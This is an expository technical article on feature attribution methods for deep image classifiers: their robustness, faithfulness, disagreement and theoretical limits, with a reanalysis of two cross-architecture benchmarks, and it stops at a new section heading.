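# Robustness and aggregation of feature attribution methods for deep image classifiers

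## Attribution maps, stability and faithfulness

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual decisions of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, an attribution method scores each pixel or region of a picture by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. The grid of scores is called an attribution map, heat map or saliency map, and people usually view it as a coloured layer over the picture. A radiologist might use one to check whether a network's pneumonia score depends on the lungs or on a watermark in the corner of the X-ray.

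Attribution maps are unstable. Two methods applied to the same decision often highlight different pixels, and a single method can produce a different map if the image changes invisibly, the network is retrained, or a network with a different architecture is used. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to make the maps more stable by aggregation, combining several maps of one image into a single map. Whether aggregation helps, and whether it helps more in deep networks and on hard tasks, depends on how the quality of a map is judged.

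### What an image classifier computes

A classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ from the pixel values $x$ and picks the class with the highest score. An attribution map explains one of these scores, normally the highest, which we write as $f(x)$. For an image with $d$ pixels, the map $\phi(x)$ is a list of $d$ numbers. It applies only to that image and that network. For a chest X-ray, a high value on a shadow in the lung means that the network's output depended on the shadow, but doesn't show whether the shadow is related to pneumonia.

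"Depended" is ambiguous here. It can mean that the output would change if the pixel were slightly brighter, that the output would fall if the pixel were removed, or that the pixel accounts for a share of the difference in output between this image and a black one. For a non-linear network these are different quantities, and each has its own attribution methods.

Most of the networks in this field are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, producing a stack of grids called feature maps. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier ones, so the grids get coarser and each cell covers more of the image. Between layers there is usually a ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. The class score is usually a piecewise linear function of the pixels, so its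 graph consists of flat pieces and its slope changes abruptly where they meet.

Residual networks, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 (the number counts layers), add shortcuts around blocks of layers, so a block that computes $F(z)$ outputs $z+F(z)$. Signals can then bypass the block in both the forward and backward passes, which makes very deep networks trainable. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector and repeatedly mix the vectors by attention, a weighted average over all patches. They have no last convolutional layer and normally use a smoother activation function than the ReLU, so attribution methods that rely on that layer or on the ReLU need adapting.

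### The attribution methods

The simplest method is the input gradient, $\phi(x)=\partial f/\partial x$, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced it as a class saliency map, and it is still called Saliency.

Raw gradients look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient at one pixel along a path so short that the first and last images look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the gradient swung sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

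$$\phi_{SG}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image, and the paper that introduced it reports little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. VarGrad takes the variance of the same maps instead of their mean, so it highlights pixels whose gradient varies across the copies.

Gradients have another weakness, saturation: a feature can matter a great deal to the score while the slope at this particular image is close to zero. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $b$, often a black image, to the actual image. Pixel $i$ receives

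$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big((1-t)\,b+t\,x\big)\,dt ,$$

where $\partial_i f$ is the slope of the score with respect to that pixel. The values add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, a property known as completeness.

Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradient computation by passing a value back through each ReLU only where both the activation and the backpropagated value are positive, which gives crisp maps. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where it averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$ and enlarges the resulting coarse grid to the size of the image.

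Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards, layer by layer. It divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, keeping the total roughly constant. The common $\varepsilon$ variant adds a small constant to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. For ReLU networks without bias terms, this variant equals the gradient multiplied by the input, a result that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) cite in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

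The remaining three methods need only the network's outputs. Occlusion covers part of the image, for instance with a grey square, and records how far the score drops. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. LIME blanks out random sets of regions in copies of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution. RISE multiplies the image by many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the score of the masked image.

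Saliency, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM all depend on gradients, and LRP depends on a closely related quantity. Kinks and flat regions in the score function can cause errors in several of these methods at once. LIME, occlusion and RISE avoid this problem, but they all query the network on images with regions masked out, which are unlike anything in its training data. Because gradient-based methods can share errors, aggregating five gradient-based maps of an image provides much less information than aggregating five independent measurements.

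### Four things that can change

Stability is how little an attribution map changes when something that should not affect it changes. A stability result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter changed.

An experimenter can test the stability of an attribution map by adding a small amount of noise to the input. Stability under this change is called robustness. The experimenter can also retrain the same architecture on the same data from a different random initialization, or train a different architecture for the same task. A fourth comparison keeps the image and the network fixed and changes only the attribution method. The difference between the resulting maps is called disagreement.

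A change in the map is stronger evidence of a fault when it follows noise than when it follows retraining. If the noise barely affects the score, a large change in the map is hard to justify, although the slope may really have changed. After retraining, an identical map would sometimes be wrong, because two networks with equal accuracy can rely on different pixels. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models use two such features in opposite order, a ranking can be faithful to both models and the same for both only by leaving the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete. The proof, which has been checked by computer in Lean, does not depend on the type of model. The worked cases are decision-tree ensembles and sparse linear regression, not image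 networks, but neighbouring pixels are typically very strongly correlated.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that a trustworthy method should give similar maps for similar cases and different maps for different cases. Most stability experiments leave out the second requirement. They want a method to meet both requirements before it is compared with others, since several methods can agree and all be wrong. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave open how closely passing these tests corresponds to giving correct explanations.

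### Measures of robustness and faithfulness

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined the usual measure of robustness, Max-Sensitivity. It is the largest change in the map within a small radius $r$ of the image:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le r}\|\phi(x+\varepsilon)-\phi(x)\| .$$

In practice, one samples perturbations and keeps the largest change in the attribution. Average-Sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean, $\mathbb E_\varepsilon\|\phi(x+\varepsilon)-\phi(x)\|$. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defined it and restricted the comparison to nearby points with the same model output. Later work, such as *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024), simply adds random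 noise. Lower is better for both measures.

Faithfulness is how well the scores match what happens to the output when the scored pixels change. Yeh and colleagues measure its absence. Subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the image, use the map to predict the fall in the score, and average the squared error:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower Infidelity and higher Faithfulness Correlation indicate a more faithful map. Faithfulness Correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, resets random sets of pixels of a fixed size to a baseline and correlates the sum of their attributions with the drop in the model's score. Doubling every value in a map leaves this correlation unchanged but can greatly increase Infidelity, so a ranking by Infidelity partly reflects how the experimenter scaled the maps.

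Rieger and Hansen (2020) introduced the region-removal score in *IROF* (iterative removal of features). They objected to removing single pixels because a missing pixel's neighbours still carry most of its information. Their procedure divides the image into coherent segments and ranks them by mean attribution. It then replaces the segments one by one with the dataset's average colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the class score as a fraction of the original. The final score is the area over the resulting curve, averaged over images, so a map scores high if replacing the first few segments sharply lowers the class score.

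An attribution method can do well on single pixels and badly on regions. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that one method may find the few pixels whose removal hurts the prediction most, while another finds the right area. Results also depend on the colour that replaces the removed pixels. When Rieger and Hansen compared Saliency with random removal on forty images, the difference was significant with the average colour ($p\approx 4\times10^{-6}$) but not with black ($p=0.12$).

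### A four-pixel example

Take an "image" of four pixels, all with value 1, and a classifier

$$f(x)=3x_1+2\min(1,\,x_2+x_3).$$

Pixel 1 affects the score on its own. Pixels 2 and 3 carry the same evidence, so either one is enough. Pixel 4 has no effect. The score is 5, and it falls to 0 when all the pixels are set to zero.

Occluding one pixel at a time gives the map $(3,0,0,0)$, because removing pixel 2 or pixel 3 alone does not lower the score. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives $(3,1,1,0)$, because pixels 2 and 3 raise the score together until their sum reaches 1, halfway from black to the full image, and so receive equal attribution. A third map, included for comparison, assigns 1.25 to every pixel of every image.

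To compute Infidelity, remove pixels by setting them to zero. Removing pixels 2 and 3 together lowers the score by 2. Occlusion predicts a fall of 0, a squared error of 4; Integrated Gradients predicts 2, an error of 0. Averaging over all sets of a given size yields:

| Map | Values | One pixel removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
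| Integrated Gradients | (3, 1, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Constant | (1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25) | 1.94 | 2.25 | 1.44 |

Occlusion scores best when pixels are removed one at a time, and it ties with Integrated Gradients when they are removed two at a time. Integrated Gradients scores best at three, where even the constant map scores better than occlusion. The network and the maps are the same in every column. Faithfulness Correlation differs between the tied methods at two pixels, with 0.94 for Integrated Gradients and 0.87 for occlusion. It is undefined for the constant map because that map's predictions never vary.

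In general, which method scores best on Infidelity depends on the perturbation. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient minimises Infidelity for vanishingly small changes to single pixels, occlusion for the removal of single pixels, and Shapley values (a pixel's average contribution over all possible subsets of the other pixels) for a certain distribution over subsets. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore includes the perturbation distribution in its definition of the measure. An Infidelity value reported without that distribution is hard to interpret.

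Gradient maps can be unstable on the same classifier. At the image $(1,\,0.52,\,0.5,\,1)$, just past the crease at $x_2+x_3=1$, the gradient is $(3,0,0,0)$. Darkening pixel 2 by 0.03 changes the gradient to $(3,2,2,0)$, a jump of 2.83, while the score falls only from 5 to 4.98. Max-Sensitivity at that radius is therefore 2.83, but Average-Sensitivity is only 0.28 if one in ten sampled perturbations crosses the crease. The same darkening moves the Integrated Gradients map by about 0.04.

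### Why a steady map can be worthless

Attribution maps can't be checked directly against a correct map, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on. As the example shows, "relies on" also has no single meaning for pixels that can stand in for each other. A match with human expectations is weak evidence that a map is faithful, since the network may have learned something else.

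Researchers can test attribution maps on networks built so that the image region they use is roughly known. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network to use only the picture and another to use only the caption. Sixteen people tried to tell from the maps which half a network used. With the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, they were right in 47 to 53 per cent of cases, about the same as guessing. With a map computed to minimise Infidelity for the removal of one half, they were right in 88 per cent. Infidelity can therefore measure something useful, at least when the perturbation suits what is being tested, but here the experimenters chose the perturbation already knowing where the relevant features were.

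Stability cannot substitute for correctness, even when no such case is available. A constant map has a Max-Sensitivity and an Average-Sensitivity of exactly zero, so no attribution method can be more robust by these measures, yet the map carries no information about the image or the network. Yeh and colleagues made this point about their own measure.

Real methods can fail in a similar but less obvious way. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same even when no learned weights were left, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. An edge detector can also get a higher faithfulness score than some attribution methods. On a network for skin lesions, Rieger and Hansen measured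 a region-removal score of 30.3 for an edge detector, above Saliency (25.7) and Integrated Gradients (29.2) but below Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (about 35).

Robustness and faithfulness need not conflict. Yeh and colleagues proved that averaging maps over nearby images limits sensitivity and, under certain conditions, also lowers Infidelity. In their ImageNet experiment, SmoothGrad cut the gradient's Max-Sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59, but its Infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. The most faithful map in that comparison, which was optimised for the removal of square patches, had an Infidelity of 0.04 but the worst Max-Sensitivity, 1.33. Improved robustness alone is therefore not evidence that an aggregated map explains the classifier better.

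### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists about their work with explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree when they gave different top features, a different order or a different sign. Almost all thought the raw values were not comparable between methods.

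The team then measured how much the methods disagreed. For ResNet-18 on photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, an estimator of Shapley values, ranked image regions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels with a correlation of only 0.001, or essentially none. This difference does not show that gradient methods are less reliable, because LIME and KernelSHAP both fit linear models to images with missing regions, and a handful of regions is far easier to rank consistently than tens of thousands of pixels. In a follow-up study, 86 per cent of the answers on how to resolve a disagreement were either a personal rule of thumb or "don't know".

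Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the four-pixel example, $(3,0,0,0)$ correctly gives the effect of removing one pixel at a time, and $(3,1,1,0)$ correctly divides up the difference from black. Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many such conflicts to five choices that authors often leave unstated: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference image to use, which path to follow from it, which perturbations count as local, and what quantity a backward pass conserves. Averaging cancels errors that differ from map to map, but when the maps measure different quantities, it is less clear what their average measures.

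### Limits from theory

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, among them Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion, all approximate the network by a linear model. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood of altered images over which they fit that model and in the error they minimise. Saliency uses copies of the image with vanishingly small noise added, SmoothGrad uses copies with noise of a fixed width, Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies, and LIME uses copies with random regions missing. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation do not fit this scheme.

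A "no free lunch" theorem follows from this. Let $D$ be the largest error that the best linear model makes anywhere when approximating the network. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its error is at least $D$. $D$ is zero for a linear network, which makes the bound trivial, but it may be large for a deep one. An average of linear explanations is also linear, so the theorem still applies after averaging. However, the proof constructs a neighbourhood specifically to make the error large, and an average may still do well on the neighbourhoods people care about.

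In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as Integrated Gradients, that are complete and are linear in the sense that a feature's score depends only on its own term when the model is a sum of one-feature terms. They considered a user who wants to tell from the map whether the class score rises or falls as a given pixel gets brighter. A user who ignores the map and guesses "rises" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ if the score rises and $1-p$ if it falls. No rule based on the map alone can guarantee a better combination across all networks of a moderately rich class, because very different networks can share the same map. Pixel 2 in the example has an Integrated Gradients value of 1, yet making it slightly brighter or darker leaves the score at exactly 5.

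The guarantee concerns the worst case, so results may be better on a particular network, although the team also found failures on eight real datasets. They recommend stating the question first and then, where possible, answering it by querying the network many times.

More recently, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examined how much a user learns about a model from a map beyond what the prediction already reveals. Common methods add nothing if the user makes no assumptions about the model, or only weak ones, but they become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. On this view, the value of a map depends on the network as much as on the method, and combining more maps of an unknown network would not supply the missing assumption.

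## Thirteen attribution methods tested on eight architectures

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tests thirteen attribution methods on eight networks to see how far the ranking of methods carries over from one network to another. If the value of a map depends on the network as well as the method, the best method on one architecture may do badly on another. That would affect which methods to include in an aggregate and which single method is best to compare it with.

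### Networks, methods and measures

ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional network in the test. The other seven are transformers or hybrids and differ in how the parts of an image exchange information:

- ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer, with attention over all patches. Its class score comes from an extra vector, the class token, that gathers information from all of them.
- Swin-B restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer.
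- PVT-v2-B2 lets each patch attend to a coarser, downsampled version of the others.
- MaxViT-S combines attention within local blocks with attention across a sparse grid that spans the image.
- MobileViT-v2 is a hybrid of convolutions and attention.
- EfficientViT-B1 and EfficientViT-B2 use linear attention, a cheaper form that does without the softmax function standard attention uses to turn similarities into weights.

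Eight of the thirteen methods appeared in the previous section: Saliency, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and RISE. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. GradientSHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over several baselines. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the positions in a feature map unequally. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, and AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. The last two ran only on ViT-B/16, so the comparison across all eight networks covers eleven methods.

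The test images were 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with the object's outline marked pixel by pixel. Each map explained the class that the network predicted. The team took the absolute value of every score and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. These steps put the methods on a common scale, but taking absolute values also treats evidence against a class as evidence for it, which may lower the faithfulness scores of methods with signed values.

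The tests measured faithfulness, robustness (as Max-Sensitivity), localisation, the concentration of the map, and computing time. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, while most gradient methods took 20 to 40 milliseconds. The timings of the fast methods are imprecise, since SmoothGrad, which computes many gradients, came out faster than Saliency, which computes one.

Localisation is how well a map picks out the labelled object. The main measure was the Pointing Game, the share of images in which the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside the rectangle around the object. A high score is only weak evidence of faithfulness, as is any match with human expectations.

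### How far the rankings carry over

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the eleven methods on each network by their Pointing Game scores and then compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. For two networks, let $d_m$ be the difference between the ranks of method $m$. With $n$ methods and no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The value of $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tied methods each get the average of their ranks, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks.

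The mean correlation between rankings over the 28 pairs of networks was 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.48. Randomly shuffled rankings gave $0.00\pm0.06$. The networks' rankings therefore agree, but only weakly. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ cause most of the mismatch in that pair. Grad-CAM ties for first place on ResNet-50, with a score of 0.98, but comes last on EfficientViT-B2, with 0.55. Grad-CAM++ drops from a tie for third place to tenth. Together they contribute 132.5 of the 179.5 points in $\sum d_m^2$, while occlusion, VarGrad and Input×Gradient keep the same rank. Recalculating from the published scores without these two methods raises the correlation for this pair from 0.17 to 0.87 and the mean over all pairs from 0.35 to 0.60. Poor transfer is thus largely due to the CAM methods, which use the network's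 last feature maps.

The remaining differences may be partly noise. In the published scores for PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and the two EfficientViTs, 53 of 55 values are multiples of 0.02. Testing on 50 images would produce such multiples, whereas with 1,000 images about half of the rounded values should end in an odd digit. If those scores come from 50 images, a gap of 0.02 represents one image, and chance would reorder methods with similar scores. On MobileViT-v2, all nine methods other than the CAM pair score between 0.88 and 0.92.

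### What exact outlines change

The Pointing Game is also an easy test. The rectangle covers 59 per cent of the average image, so a randomly chosen pixel falls inside it about six times in ten. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods score 0.92 or more. Grad-CAM scores 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, but this only means that its highest-valued pixel was always inside a large, central rectangle.

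For six methods, the team therefore also computed the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. The object covers 18 per cent of the average image, so a random map scores about 0.18. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 on this measure. No method exceeds 0.60 on any network, and VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight. Grad-CAM still fails on EfficientViT-B2, where it scores 0.27.

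Scoring against the exact outlines also changes how well the rankings appear to transfer between networks. Among the six networks other than the EfficientViTs, the rankings of these six methods have a mean correlation of 0.79 under the outline score, calculated from the published scores, compared with 0.57 under the Pointing Game. Between those six networks and the two EfficientViTs, the mean under the outline score is −0.19. A correlation over six methods is rough, but it is fairly clear that the ranking stays similar across the six networks and does not carry over to the EfficientViTs.

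### Robustness

The differences in Max-Sensitivity are much larger. Lower values in the table mean more robust maps. The means come from the main test, and the medians from a second run on 100 images that covered only the two CAM methods.

| Network | RISE, mean | VarGrad, mean | Grad-CAM, mean | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, mean | Grad-CAM++, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
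| ViT-B/16 | 0.19 | 16.41 | 1.94 | 0.24 | 17.18 | 2.03 |
| Swin-B | 0.27 | 73.49 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.33 | 3.07 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 1.19 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 1.70 | 0.86 | 1.68 | 0.84 |

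Grad-CAM++ is about ninety times less robust on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 when the mean scores are compared, but about eleven times less robust when the medians are. A few images with very high scores account for the difference between the two ratios. In the second run, the worst image on ViT-B/16 scored 523. On EfficientViT-B1, a single image scored about 23,000 and raised the mean for Grad-CAM++ to 276, although the median was 0.71. VarGrad's score of 73.5 on Swin-B probably has a similar cause, since Nishankar and colleagues attribute it to a handful of images, but there is no median to show how a typical image scored.

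Grad-CAM++ sometimes produced no usable map. This happened for 78 of the 100 images on MaxViT-S, so the median of 0.77 is based on only the other 22.

Plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 had a mean of 1.94 in the main test but 0.27 in the second run, which used a different implementation. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. This sevenfold change is larger than most of the differences between architectures in the table.

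RISE stays between 0.19 and 0.44 on every network, partly because its maps are nearly flat and have little room to change. On the benchmark's scale of concentration, where a constant map scores 0, RISE never exceeds 0.04. Its peaks still carry some information, with Pointing Game scores from 0.68 to 0.92. Attention Rollout is even more robust, at 0.09 on ViT-B/16, but its Pointing Game score of 0.64 is barely better than the 0.61 of a random point.

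The benchmark contains one simple case of averaging, SmoothGrad. Its Max-Sensitivity was 26 to 51 per cent of Saliency's on all eight networks, but its faithfulness was no better. SmoothGrad scored below Saliency on six of the eight networks on the Faithfulness Estimate, which occludes pixels in batches and measures how closely the drops in output match their attributions.

### Why the CAM methods fail

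EfficientViT ends in a 7×7 grid of features, as Swin-B does, so Grad-CAM has a spatial map to use. Nishankar and colleagues propose that linear attention spreads information over the whole image and leaves the final features too uniform to show where the object is. They measured how much feature strength varied across the grid on 20 images. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B.

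The measurement is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. Attention in ViT-B/16 also reaches the whole image, yet Grad-CAM scores 0.93 on the Pointing Game with that model, so global reach alone can't be a sufficient explanation. A stronger test would compare linear and standard attention in otherwise identical networks.

For Grad-CAM++, the proposed mechanism is a division by a number close to zero. Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients $g_{ij}$ over a feature map $A^k$ with the weight

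$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij}),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is a fraction built from second and third derivatives of the class score. When every patch attends to every other patch, the denominator contains many terms of varying sign. These can cancel, which makes $\alpha_{ij}$ enormous and very sensitive to small changes in the image. Attention within windows involves fewer terms. This would explain why Grad-CAM++ is unstable on ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S but almost indistinguishable from Grad-CAM on Swin-B and PVT-v2.

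Most software, however, doesn't compute those derivatives. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, showed that the usual implementation reduces to

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+g_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}} .$$

In a test on 10,000 images with VGG16, a convolutional network, nearly all of Grad-CAM++'s weighting coefficients were close to ½, which makes the method practically the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. A few were as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241, because the product in the denominator came close to −2 and left the denominator near zero. This problem can therefore occur even in a network without attention layers.

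The formula suggests a simpler reason why convolutional networks avoid the problem. If the last feature maps have passed through a ReLU, their sum can't be negative, so the denominator approaches zero only where $g_{ij}$ is negative. At those positions $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij})$ is zero, so the very large $\alpha_{ij}$ contributes nothing. Transformers lack this protection because their features can be negative. But this explanation is incomplete, because Swin-B's features can also be negative and Grad-CAM++ is stable on it. The pattern of attention may still determine how often the denominator approaches zero.

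The explanation for VarGrad on Swin-B is weaker. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize that noise in the image lets patches near the edge of an attention window cross into the next window. But noise changes pixel values without moving patches, and VarGrad also has a mean of 16.4 on ViT-B/16, which has no windows.

### What the design leaves open

The benchmark estimates Max-Sensitivity, which is a maximum, from only three random perturbations with one random seed. In the four-pixel example, if one perturbation in ten crosses the crease, three samples will include the jump only 27 per cent of the time. Rare jumps drive the extreme means, so another seed could give quite different values for VarGrad and Grad-CAM++.

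The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and the design does not separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Grad-CAM's Pointing Game score is 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 and 0.55 on the larger B2, which might be an effect of size. Nishankar and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about which methods fail on which architectures, not about how badly they fail. They also test only one set of trained weights per network, and stability can change during fine-tuning, as it does in the chest X-ray networks in the next section.

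The results don't settle whether the methods differ in faithfulness. Mean Faithfulness Correlation stayed between −0.072 and 0.085 across all methods and networks, and a Friedman test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank higher across networks, found no significant difference ($p=0.57$). The team reads this as a sign that the measure can't distinguish the methods. But the test would give the same result if the methods differed on each network and their order changed from one network to the next. The interpretation also depends on the number of images. Scores for single images have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a mean over 1,000 images should be accurate to about 0.007. The means on MaxViT-S range from −0.072 to 0.068. Noise could easily produce that spread with 50 images, but not with 1,000.

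### An earlier benchmark with a different conclusion

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, concluded that rankings of attribution methods typically generalise across architectures, except for the CAM methods and LRP. Their benchmark, LATEC, compares 17 methods on 20 measures. For images, it uses two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0, and a standard vision transformer, DeiT, with everyday photographs, retinal scans and satellite pictures.

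In their published ranks for the 14 methods that run on all three networks, the rank correlation between the convolutional networks and the transformer is 0.72 for faithfulness but only 0.35 for robustness. Grad-CAM's robustness rank goes from 2 on the convolutional networks to 12.5 on the transformer, and LRP's goes from 2 to 14. Without LRP and the three CAM methods, the robustness correlation is 0.90. The two benchmarks' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, since most methods keep roughly the same rank across architectures in both, while the CAM methods do not.

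The two benchmarks do conflict over GradientSHAP, which Klein and colleagues call Expected Gradients. In their benchmark, LATEC, it is the most consistent method for faithfulness and robustness, yet in the newer benchmark it is significantly less robust than RISE, which LATEC did not include. The choice of measure explains some of this difference. On images in LATEC, GradientSHAP ranks first on three robustness measures that relate the change in the map to the change in the input, the network's internal features or its output, but only seventh of 17 methods on Max-Sensitivity.

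LATEC is also less sensitive to rare failures, because it takes the median of 50 scores for each combination of method, network, dataset and measure before ranking the methods. An image like the one that scored 23,000 would barely change the median. This suits questions about typical behaviour, but a radiologist reading one X-ray may care about the exceptions.

Klein and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of an image, to five of their best methods and found no substantial gain in robustness or faithfulness. Several of those methods, such as Integrated Gradients, already average gradients over many images, so SmoothGrad may have had less noise to remove than it would from a raw gradient.

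### Changes other than noise

Max-Sensitivity covers only small perturbations. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen changed the brightness, hue and saturation of photographs, and rotated, scaled and shifted them. A good map should rotate with the image, so they rotated the original map before comparing it with the new one. They divided the stability of the map by the stability of the predicted probability, so a value below 1 means the map changed more than the prediction.

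For ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored 0.47 under changes of brightness but 0.13 under rotation. Integrated Gradients scored 0.48 and 0.21. One variant of LRP scored much higher, at 0.92 and 0.80, as did Guided Backpropagation, at 1.01 and 0.82. But Guided Backpropagation did poorly when Tětková and Hansen removed the highest-ranked pixels, which fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly depend on the trained weights. All the LRP variants combined fairly high stability with good scores on pixel removal. VGG16 and EfficientNetV2 behaved similarly, and training on altered images made almost no difference to the stability of the maps.

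### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM has an advantage in most comparisons because it explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while Saliency and Integrated Gradients explain the whole network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) removed this difference by applying every method at the same layers. It treated the earlier part of the network as fixed preprocessing and attributed the score to the features that part produced.

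Rao and colleagues tested attribution methods on 2×2 grids of photographs from different classes, scoring each method by the share of positive attribution that fell in the correct quarter. At the input pixels, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did little better than chance. At the last convolutional layer, they localised about as well as Grad-CAM, and the methods improved towards the last layer in all seven convolutional networks tested. Some of Grad-CAM's lead over gradient methods in the newer benchmark may therefore come from the layer it uses. Rao and colleagues tested no transformers, so it is an open question whether the gap also closes on Swin-B or reverses on EfficientViT.

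Blurring a map, which averages neighbouring attributions, had a similar effect. After smoothing with a wide Gaussian filter, Integrated Gradients at the pixels outperformed Grad-CAM at the last layer on VGG19. The same smoothing helped Input×Gradient on VGG19 but not on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it centres the values between layers and so scrambles the signs of individual contributions. They repeated the test on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, and smoothing did not help there either.

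## Three chest X-ray networks whose stability ranking reverses

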